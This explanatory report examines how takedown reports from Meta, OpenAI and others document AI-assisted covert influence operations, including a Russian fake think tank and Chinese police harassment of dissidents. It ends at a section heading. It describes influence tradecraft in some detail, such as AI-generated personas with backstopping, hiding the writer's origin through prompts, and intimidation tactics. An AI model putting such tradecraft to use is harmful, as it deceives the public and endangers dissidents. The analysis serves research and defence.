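# What platform and AI lab takedown reports reveal about AI-assisted influence operations

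## What takedown reports are and what each company can see

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Operators may pose as local voters, invent a newspaper or pay for articles under a made-up byline. In a takedown report, a company publicly describes accounts or networks it removed from its service and explains why. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published such reports since 2017. Companies that build generative AI models (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) began publishing their own in 2024, after operators had started using those models to write posts, translate slogans and generate fake faces.

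Much of the public evidence about AI in covert influence campaigns comes from takedown reports, because only the companies hold the account records. The companies choose which cases to publish, and each sees only part of any operation. How much a company can establish in a report depends heavily on which part it saw.

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines an influence operation as any effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts more weight on deception in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and includes operators who hide their names or their intentions. Neither definition requires false content. For example, one Russian-run network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential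 representative, while concealing who was promoting them.

### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Meta calls this activity coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes the removal of a Romanian network with 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages (public profiles for brands and organizations) and two Instagram accounts. The accounts posed as Romanians who posted about sports, travel or local news. Their operators used them to manage the Pages, steer people to outside websites and comment on posts by politicians and news outlets. They gave the personas matching profiles on YouTube, X and TikTok, probably so that anyone who looked them up would find something. They also hid their location behind proxy servers and spent about $177,000 on ads.

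Most of the comments got no response from real users. About 18,300 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, yet Meta said it acted before the operation built a real audience. Meta did not say how many of those followers were real people or who paid for the ads.

Meta removes CIB networks for how they behave, regardless of what they post or whether they are foreign or domestic, so the truth of the Romanian posts played no part in the decision. According to its security page, Meta takes down each network as a whole because piecemeal removal makes it easier for the operators to come back.

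The category's boundaries are not entirely firm. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, wrote that the company routinely acted against deceptive behavior that fell short of CIB, some of it in gray areas. The definition has also changed. In May 2025, Meta still required an effort to manipulate public debate "for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at its center. By August 2026, Meta had dropped the strategic goal and defined CIB as coordinated networks that use false identities to mislead people. Read literally, the newer wording would also cover a ring of scammers, though Meta continues to report scams in a separate chapter.

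### How the reporting grew

Meta's list of its own reports begins in September 2017 with an update on information operations on Facebook. In April 2018 the company said that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind many fake American accounts, had no place on its service. For the next two years Meta mostly reported cases one or a few at a time, under headlines that named the countries involved. It started monthly roundups in March 2020 and regular quarterly reports in April 2022, when the series also covered other threats.

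Meta broke from its quarterly schedule in 2025, when it combined two quarters into one report. That December, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it announced that it would move to two reports a year to fit the timing of new regulatory requirements, such as those in the European Union's Digital Services Act. The period named in a report's title may not match the period it covers. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out in March 2026, and the H2 2026 report, dated August 2026, mainly covers the first half of that year. About a quarter of that report's pages are on influence operations, and the rest are on scams, terrorist groups, spyware vendors and the security of Meta's own AI.

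After nine years of this work, Meta counts 81 countries as sources of the networks it has disrupted, and at least 135 countries as targets. Russia was the largest source (53 networks), followed by Iran (41) and China (14). These figures cover only the networks Meta found and could trace, so they may not match how much activity each country runs.

OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, on state-linked hackers, and its first on influence operations that May. It then published collections of cases every few months. In 2026 it also began publishing shorter reports on one or two operations at a time, including *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers seven kinds of harm,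 including hacking, weapons development and influence operations. Anthropic warned that the cases were the most notable and novel it had identified, not typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common a practice is.

Google publishes two series. One covers misuse of AI, including the company's Gemini models. It started in January 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated it that November, focusing mostly on hacking. The other is an older series of bulletins listing the YouTube channels Google has removed, with a line or two on each batch. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, which tracks influence operations by states, often exposes websites and accounts that Microsoft does not host and cannot remove.

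### What an AI developer sees

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reviews more than 20 cases and reports that the operators the company caught usually used its models in the middle of their work. They had already acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, which leave traces with "upstream" providers, but had not yet put out the finished posts or articles that "downstream" platforms would see. For example, an operation that OpenAI called A2Z had the model write biographies for social media accounts, and a spam network called Bet Bot used AI-generated profile pictures.

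Developer-side evidence therefore consists of prompts, outputs, and account and payment data. It can be unusually revealing because operators tell a chatbot what they want and why, and use it for their office work. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that those updates contained information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A social network would never have received those updates. Hackers make similar mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian group that revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script.

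An AI developer can see what its model wrote, but not what the operator does with the text after copying it. To learn whether anyone posted it, the developer's investigators have to search the open web for matching material. They can miss some of it, and they cannot count the readers of what they do find. OpenAI had this problem with a Chinese operation that had placed long articles in Latin American media. The company thought the articles might have reached a much wider audience than the operation's social media posts, but had no independent way to check.

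A single developer may not see all of an operation's AI use. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different models at different stages. It reported in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that a Russia-origin operation it had already exposed once did this, using other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. Operators can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't see the activity.

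### What a platform sees

A social media company, by contrast, sees accounts, posts, followers, ads, devices and connections, starting when the operation appears on its service. In one Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, Meta could see that the operators had created some Pages months ahead, filled them with ordinary news, left them dormant and then renamed them all at once just before the campaign. It could also see that the network had about 15,200 followers and had spent about $1,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars.

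A platform usually can't see how the content posted on it was made. For example, "Ani" was an Instagram persona presented as a 25-year-old in Berlin with frank opinions about Armenia. She was part of a network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 parliamentary election and that Meta attributed to ANO Dialog, a Russian organization. Meta could count the network's 13 Instagram accounts and their roughly 10,400 followers, but it wrote only that Ani was "likely" AI-generated and named no model. If the developer of the image tool had looked, it could have seen the request for her face and perhaps requests for a dozen others, but it would not have known that anyone followed her.

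There are exceptions. Meta found that an Israeli commercial operation had connected its fake accounts directly to an AI company's service to produce comments automatically, though Meta did not name the company. It also identified some generative AI in every network in that report, but this finding reflects only what Meta could recognize and reveals little about which tools the operators used. Meta's internal data also covers only its own services. The Armenian network was also on TikTok and YouTube, where Meta can see only public follower counts.

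### Companies with a foot on both sides

Google runs a chatbot, a search engine, a cloud business and YouTube. Microsoft has a search engine, cloud and email services, and LinkedIn. Companies like these can detect parts of both the preparation and the distribution of an operation, such as a prompt, a domain or a video channel. But Google cannot read what an operator typed into ChatGPT, and Microsoft cannot see the audience on Instagram.

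The investigation of Storm-2035, Microsoft's name for an Iranian operation, shows how companies build on each other's findings. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites. OpenAI used that information to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing for the operation in English and Spanish. *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that OpenAI traced articles to five websites and short comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared these findings, and Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted users in Scotland. According to OpenAI, nobody had publicly made that connection before. In 2025 Google analysts tipped off Meta about part of a network aimed at Azeri speakers, and Meta found links between that network and Storm-2035.

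OpenAI might not have looked without Microsoft's list, and the Scottish connection might have stayed in Meta's files if OpenAI had not found the match. Because one company's investigation may start from another's tip, their reports on the same operation are often not independent confirmations.

### The Breakout Scale

Most of the reports include an estimate of how far the operation spread. OpenAI generally uses the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution. Nimmo designed it because investigators watching a live operation cannot measure whether it changes anyone's mind, and often do not know what the operators want to achieve. They can, however, observe whether its content spreads from the community where the operators planted it to new ones.

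| Category | How far the content spreads | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and no further than the community where it started | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was back to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | New communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Beijing network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, whose only visible audience was itself |
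| Three | New communities on several platforms, but not mainstream media | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press reported on them |
| Four | Mainstream media | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar and the World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake, a claim the Kremlin had spread |
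| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which senior staff resigned over the leaked emails |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can later rise or fall. Critical coverage counts too, because a newspaper that quotes a fake account to condemn it still exposes new readers to it. The categories measure only potential impact, so a high rating is a reason to examine an operation closely but is far from proof that it worked. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six because of the call to arms, although fewer than a dozen people turned up on that side, about 60 turned up on the other, and nobody was hurt.

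Early AI cases rated near the bottom of the scale. In OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, none of the five operations rated above Category Two, and that October the company put all four networks that had touched on elections in Category Two. The Chinese operation with the Latin American articles was rated Category Four. OpenAI noted that the operators may have paid for at least some of that placement, which is a different achievement from having an editor choose to run an article. Companies do not always apply the categories the same way, and the scale fits some operations better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that depend on going viral.

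Nimmo has since worked for both a platform and an AI developer, which helps explain why the scale became a common yardstick. According to his speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he was head of investigations at the research firm Graphika, then global lead of threat intelligence at Meta, and by October 2025 principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team. OpenAI therefore grades its cases on a scale designed by one of its own investigators.

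### How companies name who is responsible

Attribution, the naming of whoever is behind an operation, comes in degrees, so the exact wording matters. The weakest claim names only a place, as when Meta said that the Romanian network "originated in" Romania. A stronger claim links the operation to people. In its August 2026 report, Meta traced one network to "individuals in Russia" and another to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, without claiming that they were acting for anyone else. Even links to people can be less certain when the work is done by hired intermediaries. Meta found that the freelancers behind a network run from France and Spain, which targeted French-speaking Africa, were "likely" working for Russian individuals.

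Linking an operation to a firm reveals more about how it was organized but can leave the client unknown. Since 2022, Meta has attributed Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates real news sites, to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. OpenAI was more tentative about Stop News, which it found "consistent with" the work of a marketing company, meaning that the evidence fits that explanation but might fit others.

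Claims that link an operation to a state need the most support, and companies hedge them the most. Meta calls ANO Dialog "state-linked" because Moscow's city government founded it in 2019. To tie it to Doppelganger, Meta cited the US Department of Justice, similar techniques for redirecting web links, and a contractor that had worked for both. The shared contractor is weaker evidence than it may look, because the same report describes a market in which freelancers and contractors take on work across borders. OpenAI's wording about China varies within a single report. The title, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), uses "PRC-linked", which many readers will take to mean linked to the government, while the text describes accounts "likely originating from China", which is a claim about geography.

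Attributions can also change years later. Meta reassigned a persistent Iranian operation to Endless Mayfly, the group in Nimmo's fourth category, in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Meta also publishes indicators, such as domains and account names, so that other researchers can look for the same operation elsewhere, but it cautions that an account that merely shares a link to one of those domains may belong to an ordinary user who came across it.

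## The International Burke Institute: one Russian operation seen by OpenAI and by Meta

In August 2026, OpenAI and Meta both reported on a Russian operation built around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute (IBI). OpenAI found it while investigating AI-generated social media posts, and Meta removed a network of accounts after OpenAI shared information. The two companies held different records of the same operation, so readers can compare their findings point by point. Journalists have since uncovered some of the details that neither company could.

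### The institute and its index

The IBI presents itself as an independent "expert community" in Tel Aviv. Its website dates from February 2025, and it registered as an Israeli nonprofit that July, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026). Its main product is the Burke Sovereignty Index, a ranking that supposedly measures how independent nearly 200 countries are in seven areas, including "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) reported that the United States comes first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. France is 19th and Germany 21st, according to Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России*.

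The Russian slant is easier to see in the country reports than in the ranking they were built on, which put the United States first. Many of the reports were about governments that criticize Russia's war on Ukraine. OpenAI quoted one that compared France under President Macron to a safe that someone had opened and was selling off in parts. Another said that President Trump arrived in Beijing with the world's highest sovereignty score and then gave some of that autonomy away.

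The website also listed hundreds of experts, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, did not know he was listed until Šlerka's newsroom contacted him. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt counted at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's employer. None of them had heard of the institute. The Burke Institute named the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and a Stockholm peace research institute as partners, but all five told The Insider that they had never worked with it.

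OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the website linked to its experts, published between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and some had the wrong author. For example, a paper on migration by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators wanted respectable content while hiding where it came from. But some of the misattribution may have been carelessness, since one of the paper's real authors is Kate Hooper and the food chemist is Kate Howell.

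Other texts on the site seem to have been translated from a Slavic language. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the government of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. A German or English writer would be unlikely to use the word, but a machine translator could easily leave it in.

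The institute denies being part of an influence operation. The Jerusalem Post quoted the institute's claim that it publishes original research and keeps an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". That claim is hard to reconcile with the migration paper. Brandt noted that the institute's rebuttal was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial.

### What the operators did with ChatGPT

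The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found the results on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some appeared under the institute's name and logo. Others came from accounts that looked like ordinary users but did little except share IBI articles. OpenAI thought these accounts were probably fake.

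They also had the model write replies to real people on Substack. The replies covered a range of subjects and usually asked the other person to follow the institute's channel. A new account with no audience can reach someone else's readers this way.

Two of the operators also worked on Telegram channels. One generated German-language posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. The other made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity. OpenAI did not say who the summaries were for.

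One of these channels, "American Observer", posed as an American outlet. Its profile picture came from ChatGPT, but its description offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which suggests that the operators hadn't used the model to check their English. They were inconsistent about hiding their origins.

OpenAI says its models did not produce the articles on the institute's website or the country reports, though the operators may have used another company's models.

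OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute's material, but some coverage gave ChatGPT a much larger role. The summary above Brandt's article says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, "complete with papers", and The Insider wrote that OpenAI had traced the institute's published material to ChatGPT. The difference matters for judging what AI contributed, because the website was the most convincing part of the operation. The operators seem to have filled much of it by copying, which is easy and was possible long before chatbots.

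### What Meta found on its own services

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers the institute in a short case study. Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts that targeted Western audiences, mainly in France. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on ads, paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, though Meta did not explain the use of quetzales.

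If the operators wanted followers, this was a poor return, since the Russian network aimed at Hungary's election had gained far more followers for less money. But ads can also reach people who never follow the account behind them. Meta did not publish how many people saw the IBI ads, so we can't tell from the follower counts how many people the operation reached on Meta's services.

Meta focused more on the Instagram accounts, which it used as its main example of what it calls "full-stack synthetic personas". These are invented people whose whole public identity comes from AI, including the profile photo and videos in which the same nonexistent person talks to the camera. The operators also create AI-generated biographies, research articles or graphics for anyone who looks the person up, which Meta calls backstopping. The IBI's personas posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former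 government employees.

Fake profile photos are the oldest and most common use of AI in influence operations, according to Meta. A photo alone does little to make a fake person convincing, because a reader who searches for the person will find nothing else. A search is less likely to expose a fake person who also has matching videos and a list of publications. The Russian organization ANO Dialog did something similar in its Armenian network, where the faces in the videos matched the profile photos. Meta thought this would once have taken a lot of manual work. These personas were the most elaborate use of AI in the IBI operation, but its eight Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers between them.

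Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine sites where academics share their work. These were probably different documents from the articles OpenAI sampled, most of which it found to be copies. OpenAI examined articles on the institute's own website, where the operators put real scholars' names on other people's work. Meta counted research articles among the AI-generated material behind the personas, but it did not say which model wrote them and published no sample to compare with OpenAI's.

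### Comparing the two accounts

The table sorts the main points by which company reported them.

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Only OpenAI | Prompts in Russian; instructions to hide the writer's origins; requests for logos and channel summaries; replies on Substack; copied articles |
| Only Meta | Ad spending and currencies; Instagram personas with matching photos and videos; papers by invented authors on academic sites |
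| Both | The institute and its index; operators in Russia; activity on Facebook, X and Telegram |
| Neither could settle | The role of real people in Israel; which tools made the photos and videos; who ordered and paid for the work |

The instruction to hide the operators' Russian origins is the clearest example of developer-side evidence. Once the model followed it, Facebook or LinkedIn would have received only an ordinary comment in decent English. The prompt also shows intent, which investigators usually have to infer from how accounts behave. Meta's ad records are an equally clear example of platform-side evidence, because the operators' ChatGPT prompts might not have revealed that they were buying ads, how much they spent or in which currencies.

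Some of the other findings didn't depend on private data. Anyone could have compared the institute's articles with the originals or watched the personas' videos, but they would first have needed a reason to look. OpenAI found that reason in the chat records and then gave Meta a reason to look too.

Because of that tip, their agreement that the operators were in Russia does not count as two separate discoveries. But Meta reported that its own investigation found links to actors in Russia, presumably using account data that OpenAI never had. The shared conclusion is therefore better supported than a claim by one company alone, though Meta did not describe the links.

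Both companies attributed the operation to Russia but not to a specific organization. Decode39 pointed out that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to the Russian government or its intelligence services. In the same report, Meta named the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow company behind Doppelganger, as responsible for several other networks, but it did not name the agency in the IBI case.

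The tools used to make the photos and videos remain unknown. Meta didn't name any, and the only images OpenAI mentions are logos and a channel's profile picture. The operators may have made the personas with another developer's model, or with OpenAI accounts that the company didn't find.

### Why a small operation got a Category Three rating

OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, citing some signs that it had reached real audiences. Meta's figures alone would suggest a lower rating. Much of OpenAI's own evidence would too, since typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers.

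The operation had far more followers on Telegram than on Meta's platforms. OpenAI reported that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A dozen channels of that size would have between 120,000 and 240,000 subscriptions, compared with roughly 400 on Facebook and Instagram. The number of people would be smaller, because one person can subscribe to several channels. OpenAI also did not say how many subscribers were genuine.

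The channels covered politics in five countries, and only some occasionally posted about the IBI or shared its posts, so their subscribers had not necessarily come for the institute. OpenAI's rating therefore applies to the whole operation, including channels such as Lahme Ente. The institute's own promotion would probably fit better in Category Two, since it showed little sign of spreading on any platform.

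In October, however, Šlerka found that reputable media outlets and academic texts had cited the sovereignty index and several of the institute's studies. OpenAI had not mentioned any such citations. If the outlets count as mainstream media, the operation would qualify for Category Four, even though hardly anyone followed its accounts. Šlerka also found IBI content on websites that imitated magazines such as *Forbes* and *Rolling Stone*, but those sites wouldn't count because no real editor had chosen to publish it.

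A think tank with few followers can still influence people through journalists or researchers who cite it, even if their readers never visit its website. Follower counts are therefore a weak measure of its influence, and neither company tried to count citations.

### What reporters found in Israel

OpenAI had noticed traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Meta did not mention them. Chat logs and Facebook accounts are little help in tracing such connections, and reporters learned more from bank details, company records and interviews.

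The French newspaper *Le Monde* found that the institute's website directed donors to an Israeli bank account that Dor Moriah also uses, according to Israelinfo's summary. Dor Moriah is a registered Israeli organization that supports Russian-speaking immigrants. Several people who publicly promoted the institute's work had taken part in Dor Moriah's events. One of the institute's founders also has ties to Dor Moriah, according to NEWSru.co.il's *The Insider раскрыл подробности российской кампании дезинформации в Израиле* (2026).

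A joint investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim found that the institute's founders had close ties to a man whom Estonian authorities suspect of spying for Russia, according to ipress.ua's translation, *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*. A journalist who had promoted the institute's material in Israeli media told the reporters that she had received cash for it, then later tried to retract this. If her first account was accurate, some of the promotion was paid for, but that doesn't establish that she knew where the money came from.

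Leaked documents from the SDA may explain the whole project. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* (Blau, 2026) described them in May, three months before OpenAI published anything about the IBI. The agency had recognized that its propaganda lacked a legitimate source for journalists to quote. It proposed a research institute in Israel, run by Israeli citizens with degrees in subjects like politics and economics, which would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month. The budget for the first six months was about 8.8 million rubles ($125,000 according to Blau, about $80,000 according to ipress.ua). It covered offices, legal registration and salaries for three Israeli founders. Another 3 million rubles a month would go to content and promotion.

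In *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, Lyndell and Aronov (2026) traced the agency's work on Israeli audiences back to at least early 2023, when the wider campaign included copies of real news sites such as Walla. They describe "expert centers" as a newer tactic. A registered institute with an office and a bank account is harder to dismiss than a copied news site, which stops being useful once a reader spots the wrong web address.

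The IBI closely resembles the proposal, and several of the investigations link it to the agency, but the resemblance doesn't prove that this was the same project. The plan put the offices in Haifa, while the IBI gives an address in Tel Aviv, and Blau found no indication in the documents that anyone had set the institute up. The ties between people in Israel and Russia make the link more plausible, but they don't show who in Israel understood what they were working for. The Insider also noted that attending events with the organizations involved did not mean that politicians and public figures knew of any Kremlin connection.

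OpenAI and Meta could close accounts on their own services but could not shut down the institute itself. Its website was still online when Fortune (2026) covered the case two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 22 October, within hours of the new investigations, hackers replaced the site's content with a catalog of men's underwear modeled by the head of the SDA and a "Boxer Sovereignty Index" in place of the original index. CRC's *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) reports that a newly appointed director complained that the hack was a crime under Israeli law, and that by 2 November the institute had restored the site and was publishing again.

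## China-linked operators: police status reports and posts about American data centers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a single ChatGPT account whose user the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. As far as OpenAI could tell, the campaigns' public content did not come from its models, so it had no ChatGPT-written posts to follow. It did have such posts in the Burke Institute case, published six months later, and used them to find the operators.

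In June, OpenAI reported on two more groups of accounts from China. Their operators did use ChatGPT to write propaganda, some of it attacking the data centers that AI companies depend on. Hardly anyone engaged with it, and in both reports the operators' office paperwork was more informative than their posts. The June findings also started an argument about OpenAI, because it builds data centers and was reporting on criticism of them.

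### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about her
- send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration, from email accounts of invented foreign residents
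- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- use anger at US tariffs to draw attention away from China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five topics and left out Inner Mongolia. The campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, and the user seems to have kept most of the plan.

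Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign probably went ahead with Chinese AI models running on local machines. In its written report, OpenAI said only that the operators had not used ChatGPT to run it. ChatGPT evidently did edit the status reports. If it had refused those too, the user might have stopped supplying them, and OpenAI would have learned much less.

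The user wrote in the status report that the operation had launched a set of hashtags, including a Japanese phrase that OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. Memes posted with it tied Takaichi to the far right or complained about American tariffs. A version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese appeared in November. A YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected the phrase.

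The campaign had almost no audience. No copy of the YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably saw only part of the activity, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

### What the status reports described

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user wrote about. According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, so OpenAI concluded that at least hundreds of people across China did this work. The user described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands of posts on more than 300 foreign platforms.

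The updates referred to more than 100 tactics. Some were ordinary propaganda, such as flooding conversations critical of the party with favorable or irrelevant comments. Many others targeted individual dissidents, apparently to exhaust or frighten them into silence. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, created fake accounts in their names, spread sexual smears and interfered with their livestreams. The user also wrote about targeting dissidents' mental health.

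Some of the work took place offline. The user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then posted photos of them online as if local people had made the posters. Another update described operators posing as US immigration officials and warning a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. A Chinese security official also described forging documents from a US county court to persuade a social media company to remove an account. That attempt was never completed, but the official thought the method had potential.

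An operation like this is hard to rate on the Breakout Scale, because a threat to a dissident can work even if nobody else sees it.

The operators also used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, create content and write internal documents. The user reported that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, much of the operation's AI use was not visible to any developer.

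### Which claims OpenAI could match

OpenAI searched the open web for traces of what the user described. The table shows the main results.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The operation launched a hashtag against Takaichi | The same hashtag on several platforms from late October 2025 |
| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with those words as its logo, which OpenAI had already exposed in May 2024 |
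| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | An obituary on X from August 2023, and a Voice of America story about the rumor |
| Operators got the X account of the dissident Hui Bo restricted and created dozens of copies of it | A restricted account and many copies, but no evidence of who had filed complaints |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on the same day in December 2024 |
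| Operators posed as US immigration officials and forged US court documents | No match |

The hashtag is stronger evidence than the false death or the website. It was rare, and the user mentioned it in an internal document at about the time it first appeared. Voice of America had covered the false death in 2023, and OpenAI had publicized the website, so an official who wanted to impress superiors could have claimed credit for other people's work.

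One X account also connected the hashtag to the operation's other targets. It posted the hashtag in November 2025, and its only earlier posts were nine replies from that January insulting "Teacher Li" (the dissident Li Ying) and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had described attacks on both.

This is also consistent with earlier findings. In 2023, Meta attributed the pro-Beijing network Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI had linked the website in the table to that network. Also in 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of breaking into their livestreams.

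The staffing figures, the number of accounts and the choice of AI models come from what the user wrote. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that all of this came from one ChatGPT account. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, wrote that the official used ChatGPT "like a diary". That comparison makes the reports sound more candid than they may have been. People write status reports for their superiors, so these reports are weak evidence that the operation succeeded.

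The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers or given up entirely, but Teacher Li's and Hui Bo's accounts were still active at the end of November 2025. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. An official would have little reason to invent such a poor result. However, 300 is a high bar, and some of the other posts may have reached smaller audiences.

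Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that the report clearly demonstrated how China uses AI to enhance its information operations. The report shows that at least one official used AI for paperwork, but the evidence that AI made the campaigns more effective is much weaker. One Pixiv user had labeled four of their five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, and almost nobody viewed them.

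### Comics about electricity bills

OpenAI's June report starts with a group of accounts it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese. They used VPNs to reach it because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They asked for short English comments, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, that claimed AI data centers were raising household electricity bills.

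Their material was surprisingly technical. OpenAI described a request for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to guarantee that they will be available in a future year. The operators took the facts from a genuine regional newspaper. They wanted the comments to argue that data centers increase peak demand, which raises auction prices, and that families end up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the posts attacked data centers.

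The group also targeted Chinese people living abroad. Its operators asked the model for insults aimed at Teacher Li, but it refused. In another effort, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer now living in the United States to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person who might not have known who was asking for it.

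The operators also asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to accounts and manage interactions on several social media platforms. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT supplied the code or whether the code worked. The operators made clerical requests too, such as extracting usernames from text, adding the start of a web link to each one and formatting the results for a worksheet. This kind of help could save an operator time without making the propaganda more persuasive.

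### Tariffs, cartoons and a supposed ChatGPT breach

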